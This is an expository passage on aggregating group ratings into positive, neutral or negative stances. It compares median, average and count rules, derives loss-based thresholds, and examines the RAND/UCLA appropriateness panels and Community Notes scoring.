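When the number of members is even, two ratings fall in the middle, and the majority grade is the lower one. This convention treats the positive and negative sides unequally. On issue 3, the six ratings in order are -1, 0, 0, +1, +1 and +1, so the middle two are 0 and +1, and the majority grade is 0. If the issue were worded as its opposite, the middle two would be -1 and 0, and the majority grade would be -1. A group that wants to treat both sides equally can require both middle ratings to be on a side before it takes that side. With this amendment, the three methods compare as follows.

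| Issue | Average, thresholds -1/3 and +1/3 | Shares, thresholds 1/4 and 1/2 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | neutral | positive |
| 2 | positive | positive | positive |
| 3 | positive | positive | neutral |
| 4 and 5 | neutral | neutral | neutral |

The median and the separate counts give opposite results on issues 1 and 3. Issue 1 gets a positive stance under the median because a clear majority supports it, but not under the separate counts, because two members oppose it. Issue 3 gets a positive stance under the separate counts because it has little opposition, but not under the median, because exactly half of the group supports it and a positive median requires more than half. A group will prefer the median if it cares most about having a majority, and the separate counts if it cares most about avoiding resistance.

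The bridge committee has an odd number of members, seven, and none are neutral, so the median gives the same result as simple majority. It is positive on the danger and the money but negative on the repair. Because the issues are linked, these stances contradict each other, a problem that the average with thresholds of -1/3 and +1/3 avoided.

### Exaggerated ratings

On a finer scale, the median can resist a single extreme rating better than the average. Suppose five members rate an issue +0.2, +0.4, +0.4, +0.6 and +0.8. The average is 0.48 and the median is 0.4, so with h at 1/3 the stance is positive either way. If the member at +0.2 changes their rating to -1, the average falls to 0.24 and the stance becomes neutral, while the median stays at 0.4. A single member can move the average by up to two divided by the number of members, which is 0.4 in a group of five, but can move the median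 only as far as the next rating in order.

This gives members a reason to exaggerate when the group uses the average, assuming their preferences are what economists call single-peaked. Each member then likes the group's rating best when it equals their own true rating, and less the further it moves away on either side. The member whose true rating is +0.2 finds an average of 0.48 too high. If she claims -1 instead, the average falls to 0.24, close to her true rating.

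The others can do the same. Those at +0.6 and +0.8 now find the average too low and claim +1, and the two at +0.4 adjust their ratings to compensate. One stable outcome, where nobody can gain by changing their rating again, is -1, +0.5, +0.5, +1 and +1. The average is then 0.4, which is reasonable and in this example equals the median of the true ratings. But the ratings in the table no longer match anyone's true view, and three of the five are at the ends of the scale although no member holds an extreme view.

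Under the median, members gain nothing by misreporting their ratings. The member at +0.2 finds 0.4 too high, but her rating is already below it, so lowering it further doesn't change the median. She can change the median only by moving her rating above it, which can only raise it. The same holds in reverse for members who find the median too low. A member whose rating is the median already has the result he wants.

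In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin studied rules that treat members equally and use only the rating each member declares as ideal. He showed that, when preferences are single-peaked, such a rule never lets anyone gain by misreporting if and only if it takes the median of the members' ratings together with some extra ratings fixed in advance.

The extra ratings can widen the neutral zone. When seven members rate an issue -1, 0 or +1 and two permanent zeros are added, the median of the nine ratings is +1 only if at least five members rate the issue +1, and -1 only if at least five rate it -1. With four extra zeros, either side needs six members, and with six extra zeros, it needs all seven. A rule that requires a fixed number of supporters is therefore equivalent to taking the median with added zeros, and it gives nobody a reason to exaggerate.

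A rule that requires a lead, however, lets neutral members gain by exaggerating. Members at +1 or -1 on a three-level scale have no room to exaggerate. Suppose that four of seven members are for an issue, one is against and two are neutral. The average is 3/7, and with thresholds of -1/3 and +1/3 the stance is positive. A neutral member who wants a neutral stance can rate the issue -1, which lowers the average to 2/7 and makes the stance neutral. Separate counts have the same weakness. On issue 3, a neutral member who switches to -1 raises the opposition share from 1/6 to 1/3, which is enough to turn a positive stance into a neutral one.

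If a positive stance requires a certain number of supporters, a neutral member gains nothing by giving a negative rating instead, because both ratings withhold support equally. Moulin's theorem implies that no rule that treats members equally can both prevent this kind of misreporting and give neutral and negative ratings different effects on a positive stance.

All of this assumes that members care about one issue at a time and know roughly how the others will rate it. Exaggeration is therefore less of a risk when committee members rate privately before any discussion than when they announce their ratings in turn.

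### Intensity and the rater in the middle

Critics of the median object that it ignores how strongly people feel. In García-Lapresta and Llamazares's example, two strong opponents outweigh three mild supporters under the average, but the median is +0.2. The median would stay at +0.2 even if the opponents softened their ratings from -0.8 and -1 to -0.01 each. This is unacceptable to anyone who thinks two strong objections should sometimes prevail over three mild preferences.

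The objection that the median ignores the size of ratings is strong only if the ratings are comparable and sincere. If members exaggerate, a rating of -1 may only be an attempt to lower the average, and the median loses little by ignoring its size. Experts who estimate a quantity on a shared scale are more likely to meet both conditions than parties bargaining over a settlement.

The median can also depend on a single person. Suppose that three of seven members rate an issue -1, three rate it +1, and the seventh rates it x. The median is then x. As x moves from -1 to +1, the group moves from complete rejection to complete acceptance, while the average moves only from -1/7 to +1/7 and the stance based on it remains neutral. The median is robust when most ratings are close together and one is far away, but fragile when the group splits into two camps, which is when a wrong stance is likely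 to cause the most trouble. Moulin's extra ratings prevent this. With two permanent zeros in the list, the median of the nine ratings is 0 whatever x is.

The average and the median are two of many options. *Deepest Voting* (2021) treats majority judgment and range voting, which compares candidates by their average scores, as two cases within a much wider family of grading methods. A familiar compromise is to drop the highest and lowest ratings and average the rest. In the example with two camps of three, this gives x/5, which stays within a neutral zone from -1/3 to +1/3. With ratings of +0.2, +0.4, +0.4, +0.6 and +0.8, it gives 0.47, and still does if the lowest member claims -1. But a member at +0.4 who claims -1 can lower the result to 0.40, exactly what she wants, so members can still gain by exaggerating.

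### Experiments with voting scales

Arguments about exaggeration and intensity depend partly on how people use rating scales, and there is little evidence about that. *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation* (2021) reports that few real data sets exist for rules of this kind and examines two. One comes from the Danish part of the 2009 European Election Survey, in which 972 voters rated eight candidates from 0 to 10. The other comes from an experiment with 26,633 voters during the 2017 French presidential election, and the paper uses only the ratings of the five best candidates. It warns against overconfidence because nobody knows whether the patterns in these two sets are typical.

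*Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) describes the French experiments, which ran alongside the 2017 and 2022 elections as part of the "Voter Autrement" project. For a month, anyone could fill in an online survey, which the organisers advertised on social networks and mailing lists. Participants said how they would have voted under several methods, including score voting, majority judgment and approval voting, in which a voter approves or does not approve each candidate. They could also say whom they had actually voted for.

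The same people used several methods, so differences between the results cannot come from differences between the voters. However, people who spend time on a survey about voting methods are unlikely to be representative of the electorate. Their answers also decided nothing, so they had little reason to exaggerate. Sincere ratings in such a survey would therefore not show that people still rate sincerely when their ratings count.

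*Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* (2016) measured the error from rounding existing ratings down to two, three or four levels. For overall ratings in a set of reviews that also covered rooms, cleanliness and service, four levels gave the smallest error in 1,157 of 1,842 cases, three levels in 450 and two in 235. For location ratings, four levels did best in 1,500 cases. For ratings of candidates in the 2002 French presidential election, on a scale up to 20, rounding down to fewer levels increased the error for every candidate.

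A table that contains only -1, 0 and +1 discards information, and a fourth level would usually recover some of it. But people gave these ratings on finer scales, and the researchers then rounded them. People who face only three options may choose differently from what rounding would predict. A fourth level would also remove the neutral rating, because a four-level scale has no midpoint.

The numbers assigned to the answers matter as well as how many answers there are. *Hidden Distances* (2026) studies voting advice applications, which match users with candidates by comparing their answers to political questions. The study kept the voters' answers the same and changed only the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree", and likewise between "disagree" and "strongly disagree". It recomputed the recommendations for a million synthetic voters, in 100 runs of 10,000. Shrinking the distance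 by a quarter changed about 15% of the matches with candidates and 9% of those with parties. However, the voters were simulated, and matching one person with a candidate is a different task from finding a group's stance.

The same can happen to an average. Suppose four of five members answer "agree" and one answers "strongly disagree", which counts as -1. If "agree" counts as +0.5, the average is 0.2, and with h at 1/3 the stance is neutral. If "agree" counts as +0.7, the average is 0.36 and the stance is positive. The median answer is "agree" in both cases.

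## How the thresholds are chosen

A committee that averages its ratings needs a reason to set its thresholds at -1/3 and +1/3 rather than, say, -1/2 and +1/2. In Yao's theory of three-way decisions, the thresholds depend on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Thresholds from losses

The group can accept a statement, reject it or defer, and deferring corresponds to a neutral stance. Either acceptance or rejection is right, but the group does not know which. Three actions and two possible states give six losses. For statement B of the bridge example, that money for the repair is available, they might be:

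| Action | Loss if acceptance is right | Loss if rejection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 10 |
| Defer | 2 | 3 |
| Reject | 8 | 0 |

A wrong acceptance means signing a contract the city cannot pay for, and a wrong rejection means losing the building season. Deferring means waiting for the treasurer's report, with a loss of 2 from the delay if the money is there and 3 if it isn't, because the city has then paid a builder to hold an offer open for nothing.

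Let p be the probability that acceptance is right. The expected losses are:

- accept: 10(1 - p)
- defer: 2p + 3(1 - p)
- reject: 8p

*Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) derives the cut-offs by comparing the actions in pairs. Accepting is at least as good as deferring if 10(1 - p) ≤ 2p + 3(1 - p), which simplifies to 7(1 - p) ≤ 2p, or p ≥ 7/9. Rejecting is at least as good as deferring if 8p ≤ 2p + 3(1 - p), which simplifies to 6p ≤ 3(1 - p), or p ≤ 1/3. Accepting is better than rejecting when p is above 5/9, but at p = 5/9 deferring is better than both. The group should therefore accept when p is at least 7/9, reject when p is at most 1/3, and defer in between.

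In general, the upper cut-off is x/(x + y) and the lower one is u/(u + v), where:

- x is the loss that deferring avoids, compared with accepting, if acceptance is wrong (10 - 3 = 7);
- y is the loss that deferring adds, compared with accepting, if acceptance is right (2 - 0 = 2);
- u is the loss that deferring adds, compared with rejecting, if rejection is right (3 - 0 = 3);
- v is the loss that deferring avoids, compared with rejecting, if rejection is wrong (8 - 2 = 6).

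Doubling all six losses leaves the thresholds unchanged, so the committee only has to agree on the losses' relative sizes. When ratings express probabilities, a probability p corresponds to a rating of 2p - 1, so the probability cut-offs of 7/9 and 1/3 become rating thresholds of h = 5/9 and l = -1/3.

A neutral zone exists only if the loss from deferring is small enough. If that loss were 5 in either state, the formulas would give an upper cut-off of 1/2, which is below the lower cut-off of 5/8. Deferring would then never be the best action, and the group should accept at 5/9 or above and reject below that.

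The calculation also suggests that one pair of thresholds may not suit every issue. Wrongly rejecting statement A, that the bridge is unsafe, could lead to deaths. If the loss from this error is 100 instead of 8 and the other losses stay the same, the lower cut-off falls from 1/3 to 3/101, so the committee should reject the statement only if it is at least 97% sure that the bridge is safe. Liu and colleagues find similar differences between types of oilfield. With a 40% chance of oil, their cut-offs favour investing in one type of field (0.25 and 0.38), investigating another further (0.30 and 0.42) and not investing in a third (0.62 and 0.65).

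### Where the losses come from

Liu and colleagues call estimating losses a main difficulty of the method, even though an oil company can estimate its losses in dollars. A committee that disagrees about the bridge may well disagree about the losses too.

One solution is to ask experts, as Lang, Miao and Fujita (2020) do in *Three-Way Group Conflict Analysis Based on Pythagorean Fuzzy Set Theory*. They sort the six parties to the Middle East conflict by overall attitude to the five issues. With cut-offs chosen by hand, Israel is positive, the Palestinians are negative and the other four are neutral. With losses supplied by an expert, the Palestinians also become neutral, leaving no party negative. The paper remarks that, with so many parties neutral, one should choose appropriate thresholds. But if analysts adjust the thresholds until the classes look right, the losses no longer justify the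 result.

The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) describes another approach, which treats the two thresholds as players in a game and adopts their equilibrium values, where neither player would do better by changing alone. Someone still has to choose the game's payoffs.

### Thresholds computed from the ratings

Lang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible strategies for conflict resolution within intuitionistic fuzzy preference-based conflict situations*, calculate the losses from the data instead. Their scale measures the conflict between two parties, from 0 for none to 1 for the most possible. In their illustrative version of the Middle East example, the average over all pairs is 0.53. They take this average as the loss from treating a conflicting pair as allied, and 1 minus the average, or 0.47, as the loss from treating an allied pair as conflicting.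 Calling a pair neutral costs a fraction σ of whichever loss applies. The cut-offs are then:

upper = (1 - σ) × 0.47 / [(1 - σ) × 0.47 + σ × 0.53]

lower = σ × 0.47 / [σ × 0.47 + (1 - σ) × 0.53]

With σ = 0.44, these are 0.53 and 0.41. The paper gives no reason for choosing 0.44. It requires only that σ lie between 0 and 0.5, and within that range σ determines how wide the neutral zone is. At 0.5 the two cut-offs would meet at 0.47, and as σ approaches 0 they move apart to 0 and 1. Applying other values to the paper's 15 pairs of parties gives very different pictures of the same conflict:

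| σ | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off | Allied pairs | Neutral pairs | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The data therefore determine roughly where the neutral zone lies, but the analyst still chooses its width. The location is also hard to justify, because average conflict does not measure harm. If the average were 0.2 instead of 0.53, the same formulas with σ = 0.44 would give cut-offs of 0.76 and 0.84. Two parties with a conflict of 0.7 would then count as allies merely because the other parties get along well.

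The paper also reuses 0.41 and 0.53 to sort the five issues by how much conflict they cause, although it derived these values from pairs of parties. Hand-chosen cut-offs of 0.52 and 0.55 had put one issue in the highest class and two in the lowest. The computed cut-offs put three in the highest and none in the lowest.

If a committee computed l and h from its whole table of ratings, changing a rating on one issue could move the thresholds and change the group's stance on another, so the rule would no longer work issue by issue.

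### Why a share of supporters is not a probability

The loss calculation uses the probability that acceptance is right. In the theory's original setting, Lang defines this probability as the share of similar objects that belong to a class, which for an oilfield would be the fraction of comparable fields that turned out to contain oil. The support share is a fraction of members rather than cases, so the fact that five of the seven committee members accept B does not mean that the money is there in five out of seven such cases. The conflict scale has the same problem, since the 2026 paper treats a conflict of 0.53 between two parties as a 53% probability that they are in conflict.

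The committee could justifiably use the support share as a probability if the two had matched in past votes, for example if acceptance had proved right in about 5/7 of the votes with a support share of 5/7. It could also do so if each rating expressed a probability and the members agreed to adopt the average as the group's own. The second condition is less plausible when every rating is -1 or +1, since each member would then be claiming certainty.

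The calculation also works without probabilities if each member's loss depends on their own view. Suppose each supporter loses 8 if the group rejects a proposal and 2 if it defers, while each opponent loses 10 if the group accepts and 3 if it defers. If nobody is neutral, minimising the total loss gives the same cut-offs of 7/9 and 1/3, but they now apply to the share of members who support the proposal. This method suits a dispute about interests if the members' losses are comparable, but not a question of fact such as whether the city has the money.

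For questions of fact, Condorcet's jury model connects votes with probabilities. It assumes that each member is right with the same probability c, greater than 1/2, whichever answer is true, and that the members' errors are independent. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, shows that if supporters lead by m votes and r is the probability of the statement before the vote, its probability after the vote is

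r × c^m / [r × c^m + (1 - r) × (1 - c)^m].

On B, the committee's supporters lead by three, a support share of 5/7, but the right decision also depends on r and c. With r = 1/2 and c = 0.6, the probability that B is true is 0.771, just below 7/9, so the committee should defer. With c = 0.7 it is 0.93, and the committee should accept. If B had only a 10% chance of being true before the vote (r = 0.1), c = 0.7 would give 0.59, and the committee should again defer.

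In this model, how likely a majority is to be right depends on its lead, not its share of the vote. List compares a vote of 12 to 0 with one of 507 to 493. The second is more likely to be right because its lead is 14 instead of 12, although the average rating is only 0.014. With r = 1/2, c = 0.6 and the losses for B, a group of any size should accept when supporters lead by at least four and reject when opponents lead by at least two. The thresholds are therefore h = 0.4 and l = -0.2 for ten members, but h = 0.004 and l = -0.002 for 1,000. A fixed threshold on the average is wrong for most group sizes.

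There are good reasons to trust a vote of 507 to 493 less than its lead of 14 votes would suggest. Such an even split suggests that the voters are hardly more accurate than coin tosses. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, treat the members' competence c as unknown and estimate it from the vote, so the probability that the majority is right depends on the size of the group as well as the lead. List shows that size also matters if members are better at recognising true statements than false ones, or the reverse. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004) that the independence assumption is doubtful too. If all seven committee members rely on the same budget figures, an error in the figures can mislead them all, so their votes are much weaker evidence than seven separate investigations would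 be.

According to *What is special about the proportion?* (List 2003), a fixed share can be the right test under one special condition, which is that members' competence falls in a particular way as the group grows. If members of a committee of seven are right 60% of the time, that figure would have to fall to 50.7% for a committee of 100. The share of votes then determines the probability that the majority is right, although the share and the probability are still different numbers. Large groups also lose their usual advantage, because a majority no longer becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

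### Conventional thresholds

Most groups use a simple majority, two thirds or three quarters rather than calculating their thresholds. List's examples include juries that need ten votes out of 12 to convict, which corresponds to h = 2/3, and the two-thirds majorities required to change Germany's Basic Law. Rousseau suggested three quarters for legislation, two thirds for matters of state and a simple plurality for elections, but said he was only illustrating the idea.

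If the group cannot defer, these fractions can be interpreted in terms of losses. The group should accept when p is at least the loss from a wrong acceptance divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from a wrong rejection. This threshold is 1/2 if the two mistakes are equally bad, 2/3 if a wrong acceptance is twice as bad, and 3/4 if it is three times as bad. Again, a two-thirds majority can be read this way only if the share of members in support equals the probability p.

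List distinguishes avoiding mistakes, as a reason for a high threshold, from protecting minorities. A two-thirds requirement lets any minority larger than one third block a decision, whether or not that minority is right. The two reasons lead to different rules as a group grows. Amending the US Constitution takes three quarters of the states, which originally meant ten of 13, a lead of seven. Among 50 states, 29 against 21 gives a lead of eight, but the requirement is now 38. A fixed fraction suits the aim of protecting a minority of a certain relative size, but the jury model gives no reason to keep the fraction fixed if the aim is to avoid mistakes.

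### When the raters are a sample

The average of a committee's ratings is exact, because the committee is the whole group. If the raters are a sample from a larger group, their average is only an estimate. For a random sample of n people rating an issue -1, 0 or +1, with support share s and opposition share o, the standard error of the average is

√[(s + o - (s - o)²) / n].

Suppose the city polls 100 randomly chosen residents about closing the bridge to lorries, and 55 are for, 20 against and 25 neutral. The average is 0.35, so with h at 1/3 the stance is positive. But the standard error is 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.51. If the city polled 400 people and found the same shares, the interval would narrow to between 0.27 and 0.43, which still includes 1/3. The city would have to poll about 8,700 people to show at this level of confidence that an average of 0.35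 is above the threshold.

A cautious city can report a positive stance only if the whole interval is at or above h, and a neutral one only if the whole interval lies between l and h. In this poll, it would report that the stance is positive or neutral and that the sample is too small to tell which. Recording the result as neutral would confuse a lack of data with a lack of agreement among residents. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so the total error could be much larger if residents chose whether to answer.

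### Reporting how sensitive a stance is

Since no method removes all arbitrariness from the thresholds, a group should publish the values at which its stances flip. For the average rule this is easy, because each issue flips when a threshold passes its average. With thresholds of -t and +t, the bridge committee has two flip points:

| Threshold t | A (unsafe) | B (money) | C (repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
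| up to 1/7 | positive | positive | negative |
| above 1/7, up to 3/7 | positive | positive | neutral |
| above 3/7 | neutral | neutral | neutral |

Any threshold t from 0.15 to 0.42 gives the same stances, so choosing between 1/4 and 1/3 makes no difference. At t = 1/7 or below, the committee's stances contradict each other. A threshold that avoids these contradictions here may not avoid them in other cases.

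The committee can also report how few changed ratings would alter a stance. With t at 1/3, if one supporter of A changes their rating to 0, the average falls to 2/7 and the stance becomes neutral. If one supporter of C switches to -1, the average falls to -3/7 and the stance becomes negative. A single member's change of mind can therefore alter a stance, even though moderate changes in the threshold do not.

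When the thresholds come from losses, the loss values at which the stance would change are more informative than the threshold values at which it would change. If the committee treats its support share of 5/7 on B as a probability, its stance is neutral, because 5/7 is less than 7/9. The stance would become positive if the loss from a wrong acceptance were 8 or less instead of 10, or if the loss from deferring when the money is available were at least 2.8 instead of 2. It is easier for members to debate whether a contract the city cannot pay for is worse than a lost building season than to debate whether h should be 5/9.

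## Two systems in use: medical expert panels and Community Notes

Two systems turn large numbers of individual ratings into three-way verdicts without simply averaging them. Medical researchers use the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method to judge which patients should have an operation or a test, and the social media platform X uses Community Notes to decide which user-written corrections appear under posts.

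### How an expert panel reaches a verdict

The RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles developed the panel method in the mid-1980s to measure how often doctors overuse and underuse procedures. A procedure is appropriate for a patient if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient, so experts have to extrapolate from the evidence. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out the steps.

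The organisers first list clinical scenarios, from about 200 to more than 3,000. Each describes one kind of patient, such as someone with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries and a low surgical risk. The panellists, often nine, receive a review of the evidence and rate every scenario at home, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They then meet for a day or two, see how the whole panel rated each scenario, discuss the differences and individually rate every scenario again. The moderator does not press them to agree. A rating of 5 can mean either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge, so it has the same ambiguity as a zero in conflict analysis.

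The verdict depends on the median rating and on a test for disagreement:

- *Appropriate*: the median is 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- *Inappropriate*: the median is 1 to 3, without disagreement.
- *Uncertain*: the median is 4 to 6, or the panel disagrees, whatever the median.

In a panel of nine, disagreement means that at least three panellists rate the scenario 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. The first row of the table below shows how a Swiss panel in 1995 rated back surgery for a severely disabled patient with sciatica. The other two rows are invented.

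| Ratings | Median | Number at 1-3 | Number at 7-9 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 0 | 7 | appropriate |
| 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | uncertain |
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 2 | 6 | appropriate |

All three panels have the same median. The last two differ by one point in one panellist's rating, which is enough to change the verdict.

With nine panellists, a procedure is appropriate if at least five rate it 7 or higher and no more than two rate it 3 or lower. The method therefore requires a majority, as a median does, and also limits opposition, as separate counts of high and low ratings allow. Its weakness is that "uncertain" covers both a panel whose ratings fall in the middle and a panel split between high and low ratings.

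### Other panel sizes and a newer test

Disagreement requires three panellists at each end of the scale in panels of eight to ten, four in panels of 11 to 13 and five in panels of 14 to 16. Larger panels within each band meet this threshold more easily, because the share needed at each end falls, for example from 3/8 in a panel of eight to 3/10 in a panel of ten. Panels with an even number of members can have a median of 6.5. Most panels count this as appropriate, which Fitch and colleagues admit favours doctors' freedom to operate. For *Assessment of the appropriateness of cardiovascular preventive medication in older people*, a panel that met in 2019 to rate 450 scenarios instead treated every median from 3.5 to 6.5 as uncertain.

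Researchers in Madrid designed a test that works for any panel size. It takes the spread between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and finds disagreement if

spread > 2.35 + 1.5 × d,

where d is the distance from 5 to the point midway between the two percentiles. The further the ratings lean to one side, the more spread the test tolerates. In the table's second row the spread is 3.4 and the limit is 4.3, so the newer test finds no disagreement and the verdict becomes appropriate. Across 5,566 scenarios from six data sets, the two tests differed on only 96. Fitch and colleagues report that researchers who examined such cases mostly found the newer test more sensible.

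The newer test has a defect that the older one lacks. It is not monotonic, so raising some ratings can lower the verdict. Suppose that nine panellists give ratings of 1, 2, 4, 4, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7. The percentiles are 4 and 7, the spread is 3 and the limit is 3.10, so the procedure is classed as appropriate. If four of the panellists at 7 move up to 8, the spread rises to 4 but the limit rises only to 3.85. The panel then counts as disagreeing, and the verdict falls to uncertain although nobody has lowered a rating.

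### Would another panel agree?

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested the method by running it three times in parallel for each of two procedures, coronary revascularisation (surgery or angioplasty to restore blood flow to the heart) and hysterectomy. For each procedure, they randomly drew three panels of nine from experts nominated by specialist societies, and the three panels rated the same scenarios independently.

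| Question | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is revascularisation inappropriate? | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Is revascularisation necessary? | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It can be modest even when the percentage agreement is high. If two panels each called a random 5% of the scenarios inappropriate, they would still agree on 90.5% of the list. The percentages also come from yes-or-no questions, so they do not show how often panels agreed on whether a scenario was appropriate or uncertain.

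The differences between panels matter more when their verdicts are applied to real patients. Among people who had undergone the procedures, Shekelle and colleagues found that the proportion of cases judged inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, while the proportion judged necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that the verdicts may help to compare groups of patients but should not by themselves determine an individual patient's care.

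Fitch and colleagues suggest that the method is more reliable when the evidence is strong, as it was for revascularisation. The percentages fit that explanation, but the kappas for inappropriate use are almost identical. The choice of experts also affects the ratings. Doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest and primary care doctors rate it lowest, which is a good reason to mix specialities.

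In a later experiment, *Conducting Online Expert panels*, four parallel online panels each decided which of 11 features were important to the definition of continuous quality improvement, a way of improving health services. All four panels gave the same answer on five features, and the four-way kappa was 0.36. This result is weak evidence about clinical panels because defining a management term is less exact than judging a treatment.

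Panels can also agree with each other and be wrong. The best check on accuracy that Fitch and colleagues describe involved an operation to clear the neck arteries, which a panel rated in 1984, when only one randomised trial existed. Six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings of 44 scenarios, which covered about 30% of the operations on real patients, and refuted none. The trials did not test the remaining ratings.

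### Scenarios ordered by severity

The scenarios on a panel's list are linked issues. If revascularisation is appropriate for a patient whose stress test was negative, it can hardly be inappropriate for an otherwise identical patient whose test was positive. If it is appropriate for a patient who has not yet had the best drug treatment, it should also be appropriate for one in whom that treatment has failed.

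The calculation does not check these links, but under the older disagreement test the panel's verdicts respect them whenever every panellist's ratings do. If each panellist rates the patient with the stronger case for surgery at least as high as the other, moving from the weaker case to the stronger can only add ratings at 7 to 9 and remove ratings at 1 to 3, so the verdict cannot get worse. If the verdicts are reversed, at least one panellist must have rated the two patients in the wrong order. The bridge committee had no such protection because its contradiction involved three answers, while each link here involves two. The newer test offers less protection than the older one because higher ratings can lower its verdict even when every panellist rates the patients in the right order.

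People who rate thousands of scenarios make such slips. The moderator looks for them between the two rounds, sometimes with a computer program, and asks the panel whether there is a clinical reason. For instance, the panel might rate a procedure as uncertain for patients with strong hearts, appropriate for those with moderately weak hearts, and uncertain again for those with very weak hearts. That may be an error, or it may reflect the greater danger of operating on a very weak heart.

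Some inconsistencies survive the second round. A Spanish panel on revascularisation met again in 1996 to consider 90 possible inconsistencies among some 2,000 scenarios. Most were borderline cases in which a small shift by one or two panellists would have changed the verdict. The panel unanimously changed some of the verdicts, nearly always towards "appropriate". A European panel on endoscopy found about 20 inconsistencies among 600 scenarios and planned to settle them by letter. Consistency therefore depends on people noticing a problem and agreeing on a correction, and the corrections can shift verdicts in one direction.

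Many of the affected scenarios may not describe any actual patient. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery*, three panels rated 2,894 scenarios, but 259 of them were enough to classify all 1,020 operations in the sample.

A procedure is necessary if it would be improper not to offer it, so any necessary procedure must also be appropriate. The method enforces this link by having panellists rate necessity in a third round, only for scenarios they have already found appropriate. No scenario can therefore be classified as necessary but inappropriate, however the panellists vote.

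### How Community Notes scores a note

On X, volunteers called contributors write notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". These answers count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X says a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Unlike panellists, contributors choose what to rate, so most cells in the table of ratings are empty and the raters of one note may have little in common with the raters of another.

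The scoring program predicts each rating with a formula, which *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is a baseline shared by all ratings.
- i_u is the rater's friendliness, meaning a tendency to rate notes as helpful whatever they contain.
- i_n is the note's general helpfulness, known as the note intercept.
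- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The Community Notes algorithm estimates which side each contributor is on from the ratings alone, by finding which people tend to like and dislike the same notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the results with separate data on ideology in 13 countries and found that the algorithm captures the main line of political division well.

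The program chooses values that bring the predicted ratings close to the real ones, with a penalty for large values. The penalty weight is 0.15 for friendliness and helpfulness but 0.03 for viewpoint positions, so when a shared viewpoint can explain why people liked a note, the model tends to fit their ratings with viewpoint positions rather than a high helpfulness value.

An example shows the difference from an average. Suppose that the baseline is 0.2, that all raters are equally friendly (i_u = 0) and that each has a viewpoint of either +1 or -1. Ten people rate each of two notes:

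- Eight people at +1 all rate note P as helpful, and two people at -1 both rate it as not helpful.
- Five people at +1 and five at -1 rate note Q. On each side, four rate it as helpful and one as not helpful.

Both notes have an average rating of 0.8. Without the penalties, the best fit for note P satisfies 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n - f_n = 0, which gives an intercept of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5. For note Q, both sides average 0.8, so the intercept is 0.6 and the viewpoint is 0. The intercept reflects how a rater midway between the two sides would rate the note, so having eight raters from one side does not raise note P's intercept.

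Community Notes estimates a contributor's friendliness and viewpoint from ratings of many notes, so new ratings of other notes can change the verdict on note P even if nobody rates P again. The method is therefore not an issue-by-issue rule. Contributors also differ in influence. A second round of scoring is limited to people who have made at least ten ratings and have a helpfulness score of at least 0.66, according to a 2024 copy of the Community Notes documentation. Raters also have a reason to guess the outcome, because those who marked a note as helpful may receive negative feedback if its final status is not helpful, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026).

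### The thresholds

*COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which presents a data set of notes and ratings, gives the main rules as follows.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Helpful | i_n is above 0.40 |
| Not helpful | i_n is below -0.05 - 0.8 × \|f_n\|, or the upper confidence bound of i_n is below -0.04 |
| Needs more ratings | anything else, including every note with fewer than five ratings |

The upper threshold is still 0.40 in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (November 2026). Descriptions of the lower threshold vary. That paper uses a fixed -0.08 and *Auditing the Auditors* uses -0.05, and both omit the adjustment for viewpoint. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) adds a basic condition for publication, that the note's viewpoint must lie between -0.5 and +0.5.

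The adjustment moves the lower threshold from -0.05 for a note with a viewpoint of 0 to -0.45 for a note with a viewpoint of 0.5, so the neutral zone is wider for notes that divide people along political lines. Note P, with an intercept of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5, would need more ratings, and note Q would appear under the post.

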